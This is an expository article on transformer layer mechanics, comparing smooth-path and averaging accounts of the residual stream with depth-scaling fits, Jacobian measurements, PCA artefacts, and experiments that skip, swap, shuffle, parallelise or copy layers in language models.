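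Across Pythia models of different depths, the average angle in the middle layers fell roughly in proportion to $1/L$, while the first and last layers turned the stream sharply in every model. Normalisation alone would not produce such a rapid fall, because in the earlier example of equal-length updates in unrelated directions, the average angle shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{L}$. But the Pythia models also differ in width, so the comparison does not isolate depth. Qwen-2.5 and OPT, two other families of open models, gave similar results, except that the last layer of the OPT models did not turn the stream sharply.

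Averaging, like a smooth path, predicts smaller steps in deeper models. To tell the two apart, Liu and colleagues measured the angle between consecutive updates, which would be close to zero on a finely divided curve. The angle was large in the models, so consecutive updates were only weakly correlated. The team did not consider this decisive because it had no reference value for a network known to follow a smooth path.

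### What the loss reveals about depth

The two pictures also predict different rates of improvement as a model gets deeper. To estimate the actual rate, Liu and colleagues used data from DeepMind's Chinchilla study (2022), which trained many language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted this formula to about 200 of the results:

$$\text{loss} = E + \frac{a}{m^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{L^{\beta}} + \frac{c}{D^{\gamma}}$$

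Here $m$ is the number of entries in the residual stream, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $E$ is the loss that no model could avoid. The fitted exponent for depth, $\beta$, was $1.2 \pm 0.3$, or $1.1 \pm 0.2$ without counting the first and last layers. The part of the loss that depends on depth therefore falls roughly as $1/L$, so doubling the number of layers roughly halves it.

To see why the exponent matters, suppose a model's final state misses the ideal one by a small distance $e$. The loss is lowest at the ideal state, where its slope is zero, so the excess loss grows in proportion to $e^2$. We still need to work out how $e$ depends on the number of layers.

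On a smooth path, each layer makes the error of one Euler step, which is proportional to $1/L^2$. If the errors of different layers point in unrelated directions, they add up like a random walk, and their sum is $\sqrt{L}$ times a single error:

$$e \propto \sqrt{L} \cdot \frac{1}{L^2} = \frac{1}{L^{3/2}} \qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{excess loss} \propto \frac{1}{L^3}$$

Under averaging, the error of each layer enters with a factor of only $1/L$:

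$$e \propto \sqrt{L} \cdot \frac{1}{L} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{L}} \qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{excess loss} \propto \frac{1}{L}$$

The exponent of 3 depends on the errors being unrelated. If they all point the same way, their sum is $L$ times a single error, and the exponent is 2. This happened in the earlier Euler example, where doubling the depth halved the error and so would have cut a squared loss to a quarter.

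A smooth network can also show an exponent of 1 if its training is incomplete. Its layers have not yet learned the correct rates, and the error in each layer's rate does not shrink as the depth $L$ grows. Each layer acts for a time of $1/L$, so the resulting error is proportional to $1/L$, as it is under averaging.

| Case | Error of one layer | Total error | Excess loss | Effect of doubling the depth |
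|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth path, fully trained, unrelated errors | $1/L^2$ | $1/L^{3/2}$ | $1/L^3$ | Falls to an eighth |
| Smooth path, fully trained, errors all aligned | $1/L^2$ | $1/L$ | $1/L^2$ | Falls to a quarter |
| Smooth path, undertrained, unrelated errors | $1/L$ | $1/\sqrt{L}$ | $1/L$ | Halves |
| Averaging, unrelated errors | $1/L$ | $1/\sqrt{L}$ | $1/L$ | Halves |

The measured exponent is far from 3, but its margin of error is unclear. When the team refitted the formula to 200 random resamples of the data, the depth exponent averaged 1.01 and varied by only 0.02. The main fit gave an error of 0.3, fifteen times larger, so at least one of the two error estimates must be misleading. Depth also tends to increase with width in the Chinchilla models, which makes the effects of the two harder to separate.

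The relation between loss and the total number of parameters, $N$, also supports a depth exponent near 1. $N$ grows in proportion to $m^2L$, and the fitted exponent for width is about 1. If the depth exponent is also 1, the best models of each size keep depth proportional to width, and their excess loss from limited size falls as $N^{-1/3}$. If the depth exponent is 3, that loss falls as $N^{-3/7}$, an exponent of about 0.43. The Chinchilla study measured 0.34, which is much closer to $1/3$. This check is approximate because real models do not follow the ideal proportions exactly.

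### Teachers with smooth and random layers

Liu and colleagues then tested the derivation on networks whose layers they could control. A teacher network with 128 layers turned random inputs into probabilities over 128 options. Student networks with 6 to 48 layers learned to reproduce those probabilities. All the networks had residual connections and MLPs but no attention.

One version of the teacher used the same weights in every layer, so its states followed a nearly smooth path. The other used independent random weights in each layer, and its states moved more like a random walk. The team also varied the teacher's temperature, a number that divides the output scores before softmax. At a low temperature, the teacher puts most of its probability on a few options.

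With independent layers, the students' exponent was close to 1 at every temperature. With identical layers, it rose from about 1 at low temperatures to about 3 at high ones. At a temperature of 1, where training converged, the exponent started near 1 and climbed to about 3 as the students learned. At low temperatures, the loss was still falling when training ended after 80,000 steps.

The team also built students that imitate a better numerical solver. In each layer, one MLP estimated the state halfway through the step, and a second used that estimate to compute the update. The exponent rose to about 4 with a smooth teacher but stayed near 1 with a random one, because a better solver helps only if there is a smooth path to follow.

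These results support the derivation, but applying them to language models requires a further assumption. Real text often has only a few plausible next tokens, which resembles the low-temperature case, where even students of a smooth teacher had an exponent near 1. Liu and colleagues reject this explanation for language models because they are interested in depth's effect after training has converged. But their formula has separate terms for depth and the amount of training data, and none for deeper models needing longer training. The exponent is therefore evidence against a fully trained smooth path, but it does not rule out an undertrained one.

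The students also provide part of the missing reference value for directions. Students with a random teacher made even turns that shrank as $1/L$, and their neighbouring updates were nearly at right angles, much like those of the language models. Students with a smooth teacher had better-aligned updates, but the angles were still far from zero. Liu and colleagues suggest limited training or symmetries in the network as possible reasons. Weakly correlated updates are therefore better evidence for averaging than for a smooth path, but the two cases differ less clearly than the theory suggests.

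The paper favours averaging as the explanation for most middle layers, but acknowledges that its loss formula is based on earlier findings rather than derived from first principles, and that another mechanism could produce the same pattern. The angles it reports measure how much a layer changes the stream, but not what the change is for.

To illustrate how layers might form groups with different jobs, the researchers gave Pythia-12B the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", disrupted the embeddings of the landmark's name, and restored one internal state at a time. Restoring states helped at the landmark's name in an earlier group of layers and at "downtown" in a later group. Within each group, the recovery fluctuated from layer to layer, which the researchers take as a sign of redundant work.

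The authors compare this with published results for three other models and suggest that a deeper model has larger groups rather than more of them. Their own evidence is thin because it comes from a single prompt, and the five smaller Pythia models they tried gave "Seattle" too little probability for the test to work.

### Similar layers, dissimilar updates

Other researchers have found more regularity by studying the layers' weights. Each weight matrix amplifies one input direction the most and maps it to one output direction. Jeong, Paeng and Suh (2026), in *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks*, compared these leading directions between neighbouring layers of Llama 3.1 8B. They used the absolute value of the cosine, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

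| Weight matrix | Direction compared | Average cosine between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Input | 0.82 |
| Key | Input | 0.77 |
| Value | Input | 0.13 |
| Attention output | Output | 0.89 |
| MLP, first input matrix (gate) | Input | 0.80 |
| MLP, second input matrix (up) | Input | 0.61 |
| MLP output | Output | 0.70 |

Random directions would give about 0.01, so even the value matrices are somewhat similar. Five other models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, mostly showed the same pattern. The output directions in Gemma-3-12B showed little structure.

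Jeong and colleagues traced the similarity between neighbouring layers to training. In a 16-layer MLP that learned to recognise handwritten digits, residual connections gave neighbouring layers almost the same error signal. The leading directions of that signal had a cosine similarity of 0.95 before the first weight update. The leading directions of the weights started at 0.04 and reached 0.96 during training. Without an activation function, the weights reached only 0.26, although the accumulated error signals were still similar. This is because a nonlinear function ties each layer to particular axes, which prevents the layers from rotating their coordinates relative to one another, as the additive architecture alone would allow.

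However, a weighted average over all directions in the same network gave a cosine of only 0.25. So training can make layers somewhat similar even when their starting weights are independent, without making the full matrices change smoothly with depth.

A layer's behaviour depends on its input as well as its weights. *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (Aubry, Meng and colleagues, 2024) therefore examined the Jacobians of the updates in more than 30 models. In trained models, different layers tended to respond to the same input directions and write in the same output directions. Untrained models showed no such agreement. In two Pythia models, the agreement grew throughout training and was strongest between nearby layers. Models with more agreement also scored better on benchmarks, although this correlation doesn't show that the agreement caused the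 better scores.

Aubry and colleagues also found that training straightens the path. They rescaled every step to a length of 1 and divided the number of steps by the distance from start to finish, so a straight line scores 1. Trained models averaged 4.25, and untrained ones 6.54. A path of 40 steps in unrelated directions would end about $\sqrt{40}$ from the start and score 6.3. The paths of untrained models therefore resemble a random walk, and those of trained models, though straighter, are still far from a straight line.

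The team suggests that language models carry out "a discretization of a simple iterative process". In the simplest version of this idea, each layer writes in the directions the next one responds to, so the same change grows from layer to layer. In their 2026 Jacobian study, Fernando and Guitchounts found chance-level overlap between neighbouring layers, which is evidence against this version.

The updates alone, with the unchanged part of the stream removed, showed one exception. In OLMo 3 7B, an open model with 32 layers, the average overlap was 3.8 times the chance level, with a peak in layers 6 to 14. This pattern was absent before training, so the model had learned it. But the overlap reached only 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Llama 3.1 8B had no such peak. The Jacobians also covered each token separately, leaving out the influence of other positions through attention.

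These findings are compatible because two layers can respond to the same inputs and write in the same output directions without either responding to what the other has written. This is roughly what the averaging picture describes.

Similar weights can also produce nearly unrelated updates. Suppose every update moves the stream 1 unit in a direction common to all layers and 5 units in a direction of its own. The cosine between any two updates is $1/26$, or about 0.04, which is an angle of 88 degrees. After 40 layers, the common parts add up to 40 units, while the individual parts partly cancel and add up to only about $5\sqrt{40}$, or 32 units. The common direction therefore accounts for most of the total movement, even though it is barely visible in any pair of updates. This path would score 4.0 on the straightness measure, close to the 4.25 of trained models.

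In this example, the path drifts steadily over many layers while each single step goes mostly sideways, so neither a random walk nor a finely divided curve matches it well. If the layers are averaging, the sideways parts are errors that the model would be better off without. They could instead be useful contributions specific to one layer, such as a fact about a person or the number of a verb. Measuring angles and cosines can't show which of these explanations is right.

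At a coarser scale, layers do change gradually with depth. Fernando and Guitchounts measured how closely a layer's input directions match its output directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, this score rose from 0.04 near the bottom to 0.70 near the top, mainly because the updates' contribution to the Jacobian shrinks relative to that of the unchanged stream, so late layers mostly pass on what they receive. The updates alone scored below about 0.20 at every depth.

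They also found that about 98% of the eigenvalues of the Jacobians were complex, which indicates that the layers rotate the stream as well as stretching it. But a random matrix of this size would have nearly 99% complex eigenvalues, so this is not evidence that the model learned to rotate the stream.

### Why random walks look like smooth curves

Smooth paths often appear in plots that reduce the residual stream to two or three dimensions. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most, to Llama 3.1 8B's states for 1,000 texts. The states followed similar curved paths through the layers. A neural network trained to compress each state into two numbers also produced curves.

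PCA also turns random walks into smooth curves. If each layer adds an independent random update of the same length, the updates are almost perpendicular to each other in thousands of dimensions. The squared distance between two states is then almost exactly proportional to the number of updates between them. PCA depends only on these distances, so nearly every such walk gives the same plot.

Its shape follows from a short calculation. Let $s$ and $t$ be two relative depths between 0 and 1. Both states contain all the updates up to the shallower one, so their covariance is proportional to $\min(s,t)$. A principal component gives each depth a coordinate $u$ that satisfies

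$$\int_0^1 \min(s,t)\,u(t)\,dt + \text{constant} = \lambda\, u(s)$$

where $\lambda$ is the amount of variation the component explains, and the constant arises because PCA first subtracts the average state. Differentiating twice gives $\lambda u'' = -u$. Subtracting the average also makes the slope of $u$ zero at both ends, so the solutions are cosines:

$$u_k(t) = \cos(k\pi t), \qquad \lambda_k = \frac{1}{k^2\pi^2}$$

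The first component explains 61% of the variation, the second 15% and the third 7%. Because $\cos(2\pi t) = 2\cos^2(\pi t) - 1$, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola. A random walk therefore appears as a smooth curve in the first two components, which together capture three quarters of the variation.

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) caution in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* that interpreting PCA on time series "requires care". They used PCA to follow how models change during training, but the calculation applies equally to layers.

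*Transformer Dynamics* finds an agreement between 1,000 texts that a separate random walk for each text would not produce. But this agreement need not come from a smooth rule. If every layer of a network added its own fixed random vector, whatever the text, all texts would follow the same curve.

The plots by Jeong and colleagues raise a similar issue. The first three components explained 76% of the variation in the leading output directions of Llama's attention layers, compared with about 10% for independent random directions. This difference shows that the layers' directions are not independent, as the high cosines had already shown, but a direction that drifts randomly from layer to layer could also produce a high percentage. Measuring angles between updates in the full space avoids this problem because it doesn't project them onto a few components.

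*Transformer Dynamics* also plots each entry of the residual stream against its rate of change from one half-layer to the next. Fernando and Guitchounts counted an average of 10.7 rotations per entry, compared with about zero after shuffling the layers, and likened the rotations to unstable orbits. Such a plot produces some rotation by construction, because the point moves right when the rate is positive and left when it is negative, so any value that fluctuates tends to circle. A random walk that kept the layers in order would have been a more demanding comparison than shuffling.

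### Does a disturbed model return to its path?

A more direct test is to push the model off its usual path and see whether it comes back. In an experiment they call "teleporting", Fernando and Guitchounts ran Llama 3.1 8B on one sentence, replaced the residual stream at a chosen layer with a point from a grid in the PCA plot, and tracked the stream through the next 12 half-layers. If it moved back towards the original path, that would indicate that the layers correct deviations, as some dynamical systems do.

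Their two accounts of the results agree only that states moved at layer 7 recovered. In the full paper, states moved at layers 7, 15 and 23 recovered best, while those moved at the very start often ended up far away. In a conference abstract by Fernando and Guitchounts, which calls the finding preliminary, states moved at the start or at layer 7 drifted back, but those moved later did not move toward their original positions.

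The replacement also erased nearly everything specific to the sentence, because a point in the plot fixes only two coordinates and the researchers filled in the rest with averages. The model may never produce such a state by itself, so its response is weak evidence of how it handles small errors.

Multiplying the Jacobians of all the layers shows how a small change at the input affects the last layer's output. In Llama 3.1 8B, Fernando and Guitchounts found that this effect is concentrated in about 7 of 4,096 directions. In OLMo the number was about 326 before training and 42 afterwards, so training causes much of the concentration. But this number, called the effective rank, measures only the size of disturbances relative to each other. It falls when most disturbances die out, but also when a few grow much faster than the rest, which would move the model further from its original path.

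## What happens when layers are skipped, reordered or run side by side?

Angles and Jacobians describe a model that runs its layers in the usual order. To test whether a layer depends on the ones before it, researchers skip a layer, swap two neighbours, shuffle a longer stretch, or run several layers in parallel, which means giving them the same input and adding up their updates. The weights stay the same, so any change in the predictions comes from the new arrangement. But skipping a layer and swapping two layers remove different things, so comparing the results takes some algebra.

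### What each change removes

Suppose a state $x$ passes through two layers with update functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. As before, layer 2's update $f_2(x + f_1(x))$ is approximately $f_2(x) + J_2 f_1(x)$, where $J_2$ is the Jacobian of $f_2$ at $x$. The cross term $J_2 f_1(x)$ exists only because layer 1 ran first.

Suppose the state is two numbers, starting at $x = (1, 0)$. Layer 1 adds 0.2 times the first number to the second. Layer 2 adds 0.2 times the second number to the first.

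| How the layers run | Result in general | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| In order | $x + f_1 + f_2 + J_2 f_1$ | (1.04, 0.2) |
| In parallel | $x + f_1 + f_2$ | (1, 0.2) |
| Swapped | $x + f_1 + f_2 + J_1 f_2$ | (1, 0.2) |
| Layer 1 skipped | $x + f_2$ | (1, 0) |
| Layer 2 skipped | $x + f_1$ | (1, 0.2) |
| Layer 2 replaced by a copy of layer 1 | $x + 2f_1 + J_1 f_1$ | (1, 0.4) |

Skipping a layer removes its whole update, which is a first-order term. Running two layers in parallel removes only the cross term, which is the change in the second layer's update caused by the first layer's. Swapping the layers replaces this term with the cross term for the opposite order. Cross terms are second-order, so if both layers become ten times weaker, each update shrinks tenfold but the cross term shrinks a hundredfold. Swaps and parallel runs should therefore do less damage than skips when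 layers make small changes.

The cross term in the example, 0.04, is the only part of the result that the two layers compute together. Swapping the layers removes all of it but moves the final state by less than 4% of its length. If layer 1 had supplied "France" and layer 2 had used it to look up "euro", the swap would have lost "euro" while barely changing the state. The average error after a swap can therefore be small even when a composed result is lost entirely.

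Small updates also don't guarantee a small cross term, because $J_2$ may strongly amplify what layer 1 adds. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, estimated the largest factor by which each layer's update can amplify a change in its input. In GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, this factor was between about 0.75 and 1.8 in all but the first and last layers. In Pythia-410m, it reached 12 near the end of the network. At a factor of 1, the cross term could be as large as layer 1's update, but only if that update pointed in the direction that layer 2 amplifies most. The chance-level overlap that Fernando and Guitchounts measured between neighbouring layers suggests that this is uncommon.

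The number of cross terms grows quickly with the number of layers. Ten layers have 45 pairs, each with its own cross term, as well as chains of three or more layers. Running the layers in parallel removes all 45 cross terms. Reversing the layers replaces each one with the cross term for the opposite order, while a random shuffle leaves about half of the pairs in their original order.

### What the three pictures predict

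On a smooth path, swapping two neighbouring layers barely changes the output, because the layers are nearly the same and the cross term that the swap adds nearly equals the one it removes. Running neighbours in parallel also changes little, because it amounts to one Euler step of twice the length. In the earlier example with the rule $dx/dt = -x$, a 16-layer network ended at 0.356. Running its layers in eight parallel pairs gives 0.344, the same as an 8-layer network. Running all 16 in parallel gives 0, because every layer subtracts a sixteenth of the original state rather than a sixteenth of what the previous layers left.

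Shuffling that network would change nothing, because its layers are identical. On a smooth path, shuffling does damage only if the rule changes from layer to layer. Suppose 16 layers together add 1 to a number in equal steps, and the next 16 together double it. Starting from 1, the network ends at 4. Exchanging the two halves gives 3, but swapping only the two layers at the boundary gives about 3.995. Since the rule can change slowly on a smooth path, moving layers far from their original positions should generally do much more damage than swapping neighbours.

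Under averaging, the layers don't use each other's results, so the cross terms are close to zero. Reordering the layers, even over a long stretch, or running them in parallel changes the output very little. Skipping one of $L$ layers removes about $1/L$ of the correction.

| Change | Staged composition | Smooth path | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip one middle layer | Costly if a later layer needs its result | Cheap | Cheap |
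| Swap neighbours | Costly only if one uses the other's result | Cheap | Cheap |
| Shuffle a long stretch | Costly | Generally costly | Cheap |
| Run a long stretch in parallel | Costly | Generally costly | Cheap |
| Replace a long stretch with copies of one layer | Costly | Costly if the rule changes along it | Costly, because one layer's error repeats |

Skipping single layers and swapping neighbours therefore can't distinguish a smooth path from averaging, although these were the first experiments researchers ran on language models.

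### The first experiments, on image networks

The idea goes back to Veit, Wilber and Belongie's *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016). They trained a 110-layer, 54-block ResNet on CIFAR-10 and then removed one block at a time. Removing a block that reduced the image's resolution did modest damage, and removing any other made no noticeable difference. When they removed any layer from a 15-layer VGG network, which has no residual connections, accuracy fell to chance because each layer receives only the previous layer's output.

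Removing more blocks raised the ResNet's error gradually. With ten blocks gone, the error was still around 20%. Swapping randomly chosen pairs of blocks also raised the error gradually as the amount of reordering increased.

To explain this, Veit and colleagues describe the network as a collection of paths. Data can pass through each block or go around it, so 54 blocks give $2^{54}$ paths from input to output. Removing ten blocks leaves $2^{44}$ paths, about one in a thousand. Since the network still works, they conclude that the paths don't depend strongly on each other and behave like an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several models.

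However, the number of paths is weak evidence of what each one contributes. The network separates cleanly into paths only if every update is linear, because a nonlinear block responds to the sum of its inputs and not to each one separately. Any network that takes small steps, including one that follows a smooth trajectory, should also show a gradual rise in error. The experiment does establish that residual connections make a trained network tolerant of missing blocks, even though the network never ran without those blocks during training.

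### Skipping and swapping single layers in language models

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, repeated the test on four GPT-2 and four Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers. They skipped each layer in turn and swapped each pair of neighbouring layers, using a million tokens of text. Across these changes, the models kept 72–95% of their original top predictions.

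The first layer was an exception in every model. Skipping or swapping it made the model spread its probability over many tokens, so Lad and colleagues treat it as an extension of the embedding. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that the first layer turns the residual stream by nearly 90 degrees, a change too large to describe with an expansion for small updates. Swapping the last two layers was similarly destructive in some models but mostly left the GPT-2 models' predictions unchanged.

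Swapping layers in the middle of the stack did less damage than skipping them, as expected from the algebra if the cross terms are smaller than the updates. Lad and colleagues take this as a sign that some operations commute, meaning their order doesn't matter.

They also compared MLP outputs before and after a swap in Pythia-1.4b and GPT-2 XL. In the first half of the stack, a relocated MLP's output was more like the output of the layer it replaced than its own output before the swap. Its output therefore depended heavily on the state it received, as would be expected if neighbouring layers were refining the same thing. In the second half, relocated MLPs produced roughly the same output as before, and this was nearly perpendicular to their neighbours' output. These later MLPs performed different functions that could be carried out in either order.

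From these and other measurements, Lad and colleagues propose that language models work in four stages:

| Stage | What the layers do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and names | Early attention goes mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Work out what words mean in context | A simple classifier best distinguishes the senses of words such as "bank" from states near the middle |
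| Prediction ensembling | Turn meanings into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens become common after the midpoint |
| Residual sharpening | Suppress unlikely candidates | Neurons that demote tokens become common near the end, and MLP updates grow longer |

The third stage resembles the averaging picture. The team tested whether neurons in GPT-2 XL could predict that the next token ends in "-ing". Classifiers that combined several token-promoting neurons beat those that used only one, and in some cases beat the model's own top prediction. For the fourth stage, the team took blocks of five layers and repeated each layer once. Repeating blocks from the second half of the model made its predictions more confident, as one would expect if those layers sharpen an existing answer.

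The evidence for distinct stages is weaker than the table may suggest. Lad and colleagues say that the boundaries are approximate, that one layer can take part in several stages, and that individual tokens may progress differently. The skips and swaps mainly show that the two ends of the stack tolerate changes less well than the middle. The middle covers both feature engineering and prediction ensembling, so its tolerance doesn't reveal where one stops and the other starts. Swapping neighbouring layers also can't show that the stages must occur in order, because it leaves nearly every layer on the same side of each boundary.

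### Shuffling and reversing the middle of the stack

In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) rearranged much longer stretches of layers. They kept the first and last layers of Meta's 32-layer Llama 2 7B in place and changed how the middle ones ran. The tests included science questions, plausible continuations of everyday situations, word prediction and GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. The researchers rescaled the results so that 0 matches random guessing and 1 matches the full model's performance, and compared the median across tests.

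Reversing the middle layers did less damage than skipping them, and a random order did less still. The layers can therefore contribute usefully even when their input comes from layers that don't normally precede them. Sun and colleagues suggest that random orders do better because some pairs of layers stay in their original order, while a reversal leaves none. A random order preserves about half of the cross terms in the expansion, so its advantage over reversal is evidence that these terms have some value.

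Running layers in parallel worked better than skipping them but, to the researchers' surprise, worse than reversing their order. A likely reason is that they averaged the parallel layers' outputs, whereas a normal stack adds up the updates. With ten layers, averaging keeps only a tenth of the total update, so the run loses most of the first-order terms along with the cross terms.

This would also explain another of their results. The model did better when they fed the mean back into the same parallel layers three times, which was one of the least harmful arrangements. The best number of repetitions grew roughly in proportion to the number of parallel layers. We would expect this if repetition restores the missing size of the update, since ten rounds at a tenth of the size add up to one full update. Sun and colleagues instead suggest that some layers contribute only once others have supplied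 the right input. Adding the updates at full size would help decide between the two explanations.

Mistral-7B showed the same basic pattern, but Pythia-6.9b was less robust, especially to changes in order. Performance fell in much the same way in larger Llama 2 models when Sun and colleagues skipped the same percentage of layers.

#### Why arithmetic suffers most

GSM8K was among the tests that declined most steeply, and it was the only one that did not degrade gradually when the middle layers ran in parallel. In one problem, the model had to find the cost of three sets of clothes. With a few middle layers in parallel, it set up all the multiplications correctly but got them wrong:

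| Calculation | Full model | Some layers in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 16.50 × 3 | 49.50 | 50.50 |
| 22.50 × 3 | 67.50 | 70.50 |
| 42 × 3 | 126 | 142 |
| Sum | 243 | 192.50 |

Even the sum doesn't match the model's own numbers, which add up to 263. Sun and colleagues conclude that mathematical and reasoning tasks depend more on layer order than tasks that need only a general grasp of meaning. A multiplication in which later steps use earlier ones is plausibly a composed result, like the 0.04 in the example, and such a result can disappear while most of the text stays fluent.

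But small errors also matter more in arithmetic problems, because the model has to write a long answer and one wrong digit can spoil it. If every token had a 1% chance of going wrong, only 37% of 100-token answers would be error-free. In a multiple-choice test, the model's probabilities can become noticeably less accurate while the right option still ranks first. The steep fall on GSM8K could therefore come partly from the format. However, performance on ARC, the set of multiple-choice science questions, also declined steeply, which supports the explanation based on reasoning. A fairer comparison would use single-token answers for both kinds of task.

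### What a shuffle costs in probability

Perplexity avoids the problem of long answers because it scores every token against the true text. Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, tried every contiguous stretch of layers in Llama 2 7B. Unlike Sun and colleagues, they defined a parallel run as the sum of the updates. The last column of the table converts the rise in perplexity into extra loss per token.

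| Change | Layers | Perplexity | Extra loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 6.2 | |
| New random order on every run | 15 to 25 | 9.1 | 0.38 |
| All in parallel | 17 to 27 | 9.3 | 0.41 |
| Neighbouring pairs in parallel | 4 to 29 | 9.1 | 0.38 |

Calvo González and colleagues call the effect of the shuffle surprisingly small, and say it contradicts the classical belief that each layer builds more complex features from those before it. They think many layers work at the same level of abstraction. Shuffling the early layers or the last two again hurt performance more.

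Shuffling a third of the layers raises the loss by 0.38 nats. The model still predicts text far better than chance, but its typical probability for the correct token falls by about a third. The increase is about the same as the 0.37-nat gap between the GPT-small and GPT-large designs among the ordinary transformers that Tong and colleagues trained, although that gap was measured on different text.

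The average also doesn't show which tokens are affected. An extra loss of 0.38 nats could mean that every token becomes about a third less likely, or that 19 tokens out of 20 are unaffected and the twentieth becomes about 2,000 times less likely. In the second case, the shuffle would destroy only a few composed results. The arithmetic errors suggest that the damage is at least somewhat uneven.

Neighbouring layers may depend on each other more than distant ones do. Running ten consecutive layers in parallel removes 45 cross terms, while running layers 4 to 29 in parallel pairs removes only 13, all between neighbours, and hurts performance about as much. But the pairs also include earlier layers, which may be more sensitive to order regardless of how far apart the layers are. Groups of three performed worse than pairs.

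Running pairs of layers in parallel can also speed up text generation, because two processors can compute the two layers at the same time. A version adapted to the hardware generated text about 1.2 times as fast while keeping 95–99% of the original accuracy.

### A shuffled model that predicts tables

Layer order matters in TabPFN-3, a transformer that works with tables instead of text. It receives rows with known labels and predicts the labels of new rows. In *When Does Depth Help?*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) reordered TabPFN-3's 24 main layers and tested it on 60 datasets.

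| Layer order | Mean accuracy | Datasets where the learned order was better |
|---|---|---|
| As learned | 80.6% | |
| Shuffled | 65.0% | 58 |
| Reversed | 68.2% | 56 |

The loss of 12 to 16 percentage points is considerable. It is harder to judge how much ability remained, because the accuracy of guessing depends on how many classes each dataset has and how often each one occurs. Shuffling the layers did more damage here than reversing them, the opposite of the Llama 2 result.

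Gong and colleagues reversed all the layers, while Sun and colleagues kept the layers at both ends in place. The full reversal therefore combines the damage from moving the special outer layers and from disordering the middle ones. It is a good argument against treating all layers as interchangeable, but weaker evidence on whether the middle layers alone need their order.

### Replacing layers with copies

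The middle layers of a language model seem to do different things, even though their order matters so little. Sun and colleagues replaced the middle layers of Llama 2 7B with copies of the central one, which did more harm than any other change they tried. As they replaced more layers, performance quickly fell to the level of guessing, well below what the model achieved when it skipped those layers.

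If the layers traced a smooth path under a rule that never changed, shuffling them would do no harm, but neither would the copying. The middle layers of Llama 2 must therefore differ from one another in ways that affect its output.

Replacing layers with copies of another layer can be worse than skipping them. In the earlier example, each layer moves the stream 1 unit in a common direction and 5 units in a direction of its own. Skipping nine of ten such layers loses 9 units of common movement and about 15 units of individual movement, an error of about 17 units. Replacing the nine with copies of the tenth keeps the common movement but still loses the individual movement, and it adds 45 unwanted units in the tenth layer's own direction, for a total error of about 47 units.

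This assumes that every copy writes the same update, whatever it receives. Sun and colleagues saw something similar in Llama 2. When they repeated the central layers, the states drifted apart and left the range that later layers normally handle. The states kept their usual pattern of similarity when the researchers skipped those layers instead.

Gong and colleagues ran a related test on *TabPFN-3* by applying one layer repeatedly in place of the normal sequence. Accuracy fell by an average of 8.8 percentage points across ten datasets. The results ranged from a 31-point loss on one dataset to a slight gain on another, so some tasks depended on the distinct layers far more than others.

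#### A swap and a copy give different answers

Garcia compared replacement and interchange tests using the KL divergence between the predictions before and after each change. A replacement overwrites one layer with a copy of another, and an interchange swaps the two. The expansion shows why the tests can disagree: the error of a replacement is mainly $f_1 - f_2$, the difference between the two layers' updates, while the error of an interchange is the difference between two cross terms.

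In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, swapping two neighbouring layers near layer 25 changed the predictions by 0.056 nats. Replacing one of the two with the other changed them by 0.334 nats in the worse of the two directions. Every replacement Garcia tested among nearby pairs changed them by at least 0.171 nats. These layers do different things, but neighbours can run in either order.

Llama 3.1 8B was less affected by these changes. For all 31 pairs of neighbouring layers, interchange degraded the model less than replacement did, but for 27 of the pairs, replacement also degraded it by less than 0.05 nats. In GPT-2 Medium, the best pairs gave similar results in both tests. Layers that look redundant in one model may therefore be specialised in another of about the same size.

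In Qwen3-8B, interchanging two layers did less damage than replacement, but this advantage nearly disappeared as the layers got further apart. The ratio of interchange damage to replacement damage averaged 0.37 for direct neighbours, 0.79 for layers two places apart and 0.96 for layers three places apart. One reason is that interchanging distant layers also moves them past every layer in between. Interchanging neighbours reverses the order of only one pair of layers, while interchanging layers three places apart reverses five. The results are consistent with local order mattering little and order over longer distances mattering more.

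Most of the difference between the tests arose during training. In Pythia-410m, replacement did 0.035 nats more damage than interchange before training and 0.263 nats more at the end. In Pythia-1.4b, the difference grew from 0.034 to 0.403 nats, although not steadily. Training therefore made neighbouring layers worse substitutes for one another without making their order matter as much.

Strict averaging, in which layers attempt the same correction and differ only in their errors, only partly explains this. It predicts that copying many layers will fail, but it gives no particular reason to expect specialisation to increase during training. Layers that make different, nearly independent contributions would tolerate swaps just as well. Such layers also fit the staged picture, as long as they belong to the same stage and none depends on another's result.

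Here too, averages hide large exceptions. In GPT-2 Medium, the penalty for replacements between two layers near the start averaged 0.042 nats over 100 prompts but reached 1.00 nats on the worst prompt. Two layers can be nearly interchangeable for most text and still have distinct roles in particular cases.

### Harmless skips can hide important layers

A layer that can be skipped without harm may still have been contributing, because later layers may have made up for its absence. This is called self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied it in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind. They gave the model factual prompts, such as one asking which sport the baseball player Honus Wagner played, and measured the importance of each layer's attention in two ways.

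The direct effect was how much the attention output itself raised the score of the model's top answer through the output matrix. The total effect was how far that score fell when the attention output was replaced with one from another prompt and the remaining layers were run. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because the replacement also deprives later layers of the original output.

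In one example, the researchers disrupted the attention in layer 18, and the attention in layer 20 then contributed more to the answer. Late MLPs, which normally lowered the score of the top answer, also lowered it less when the attention had contributed less. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and would have been an obvious explanation for this compensation.

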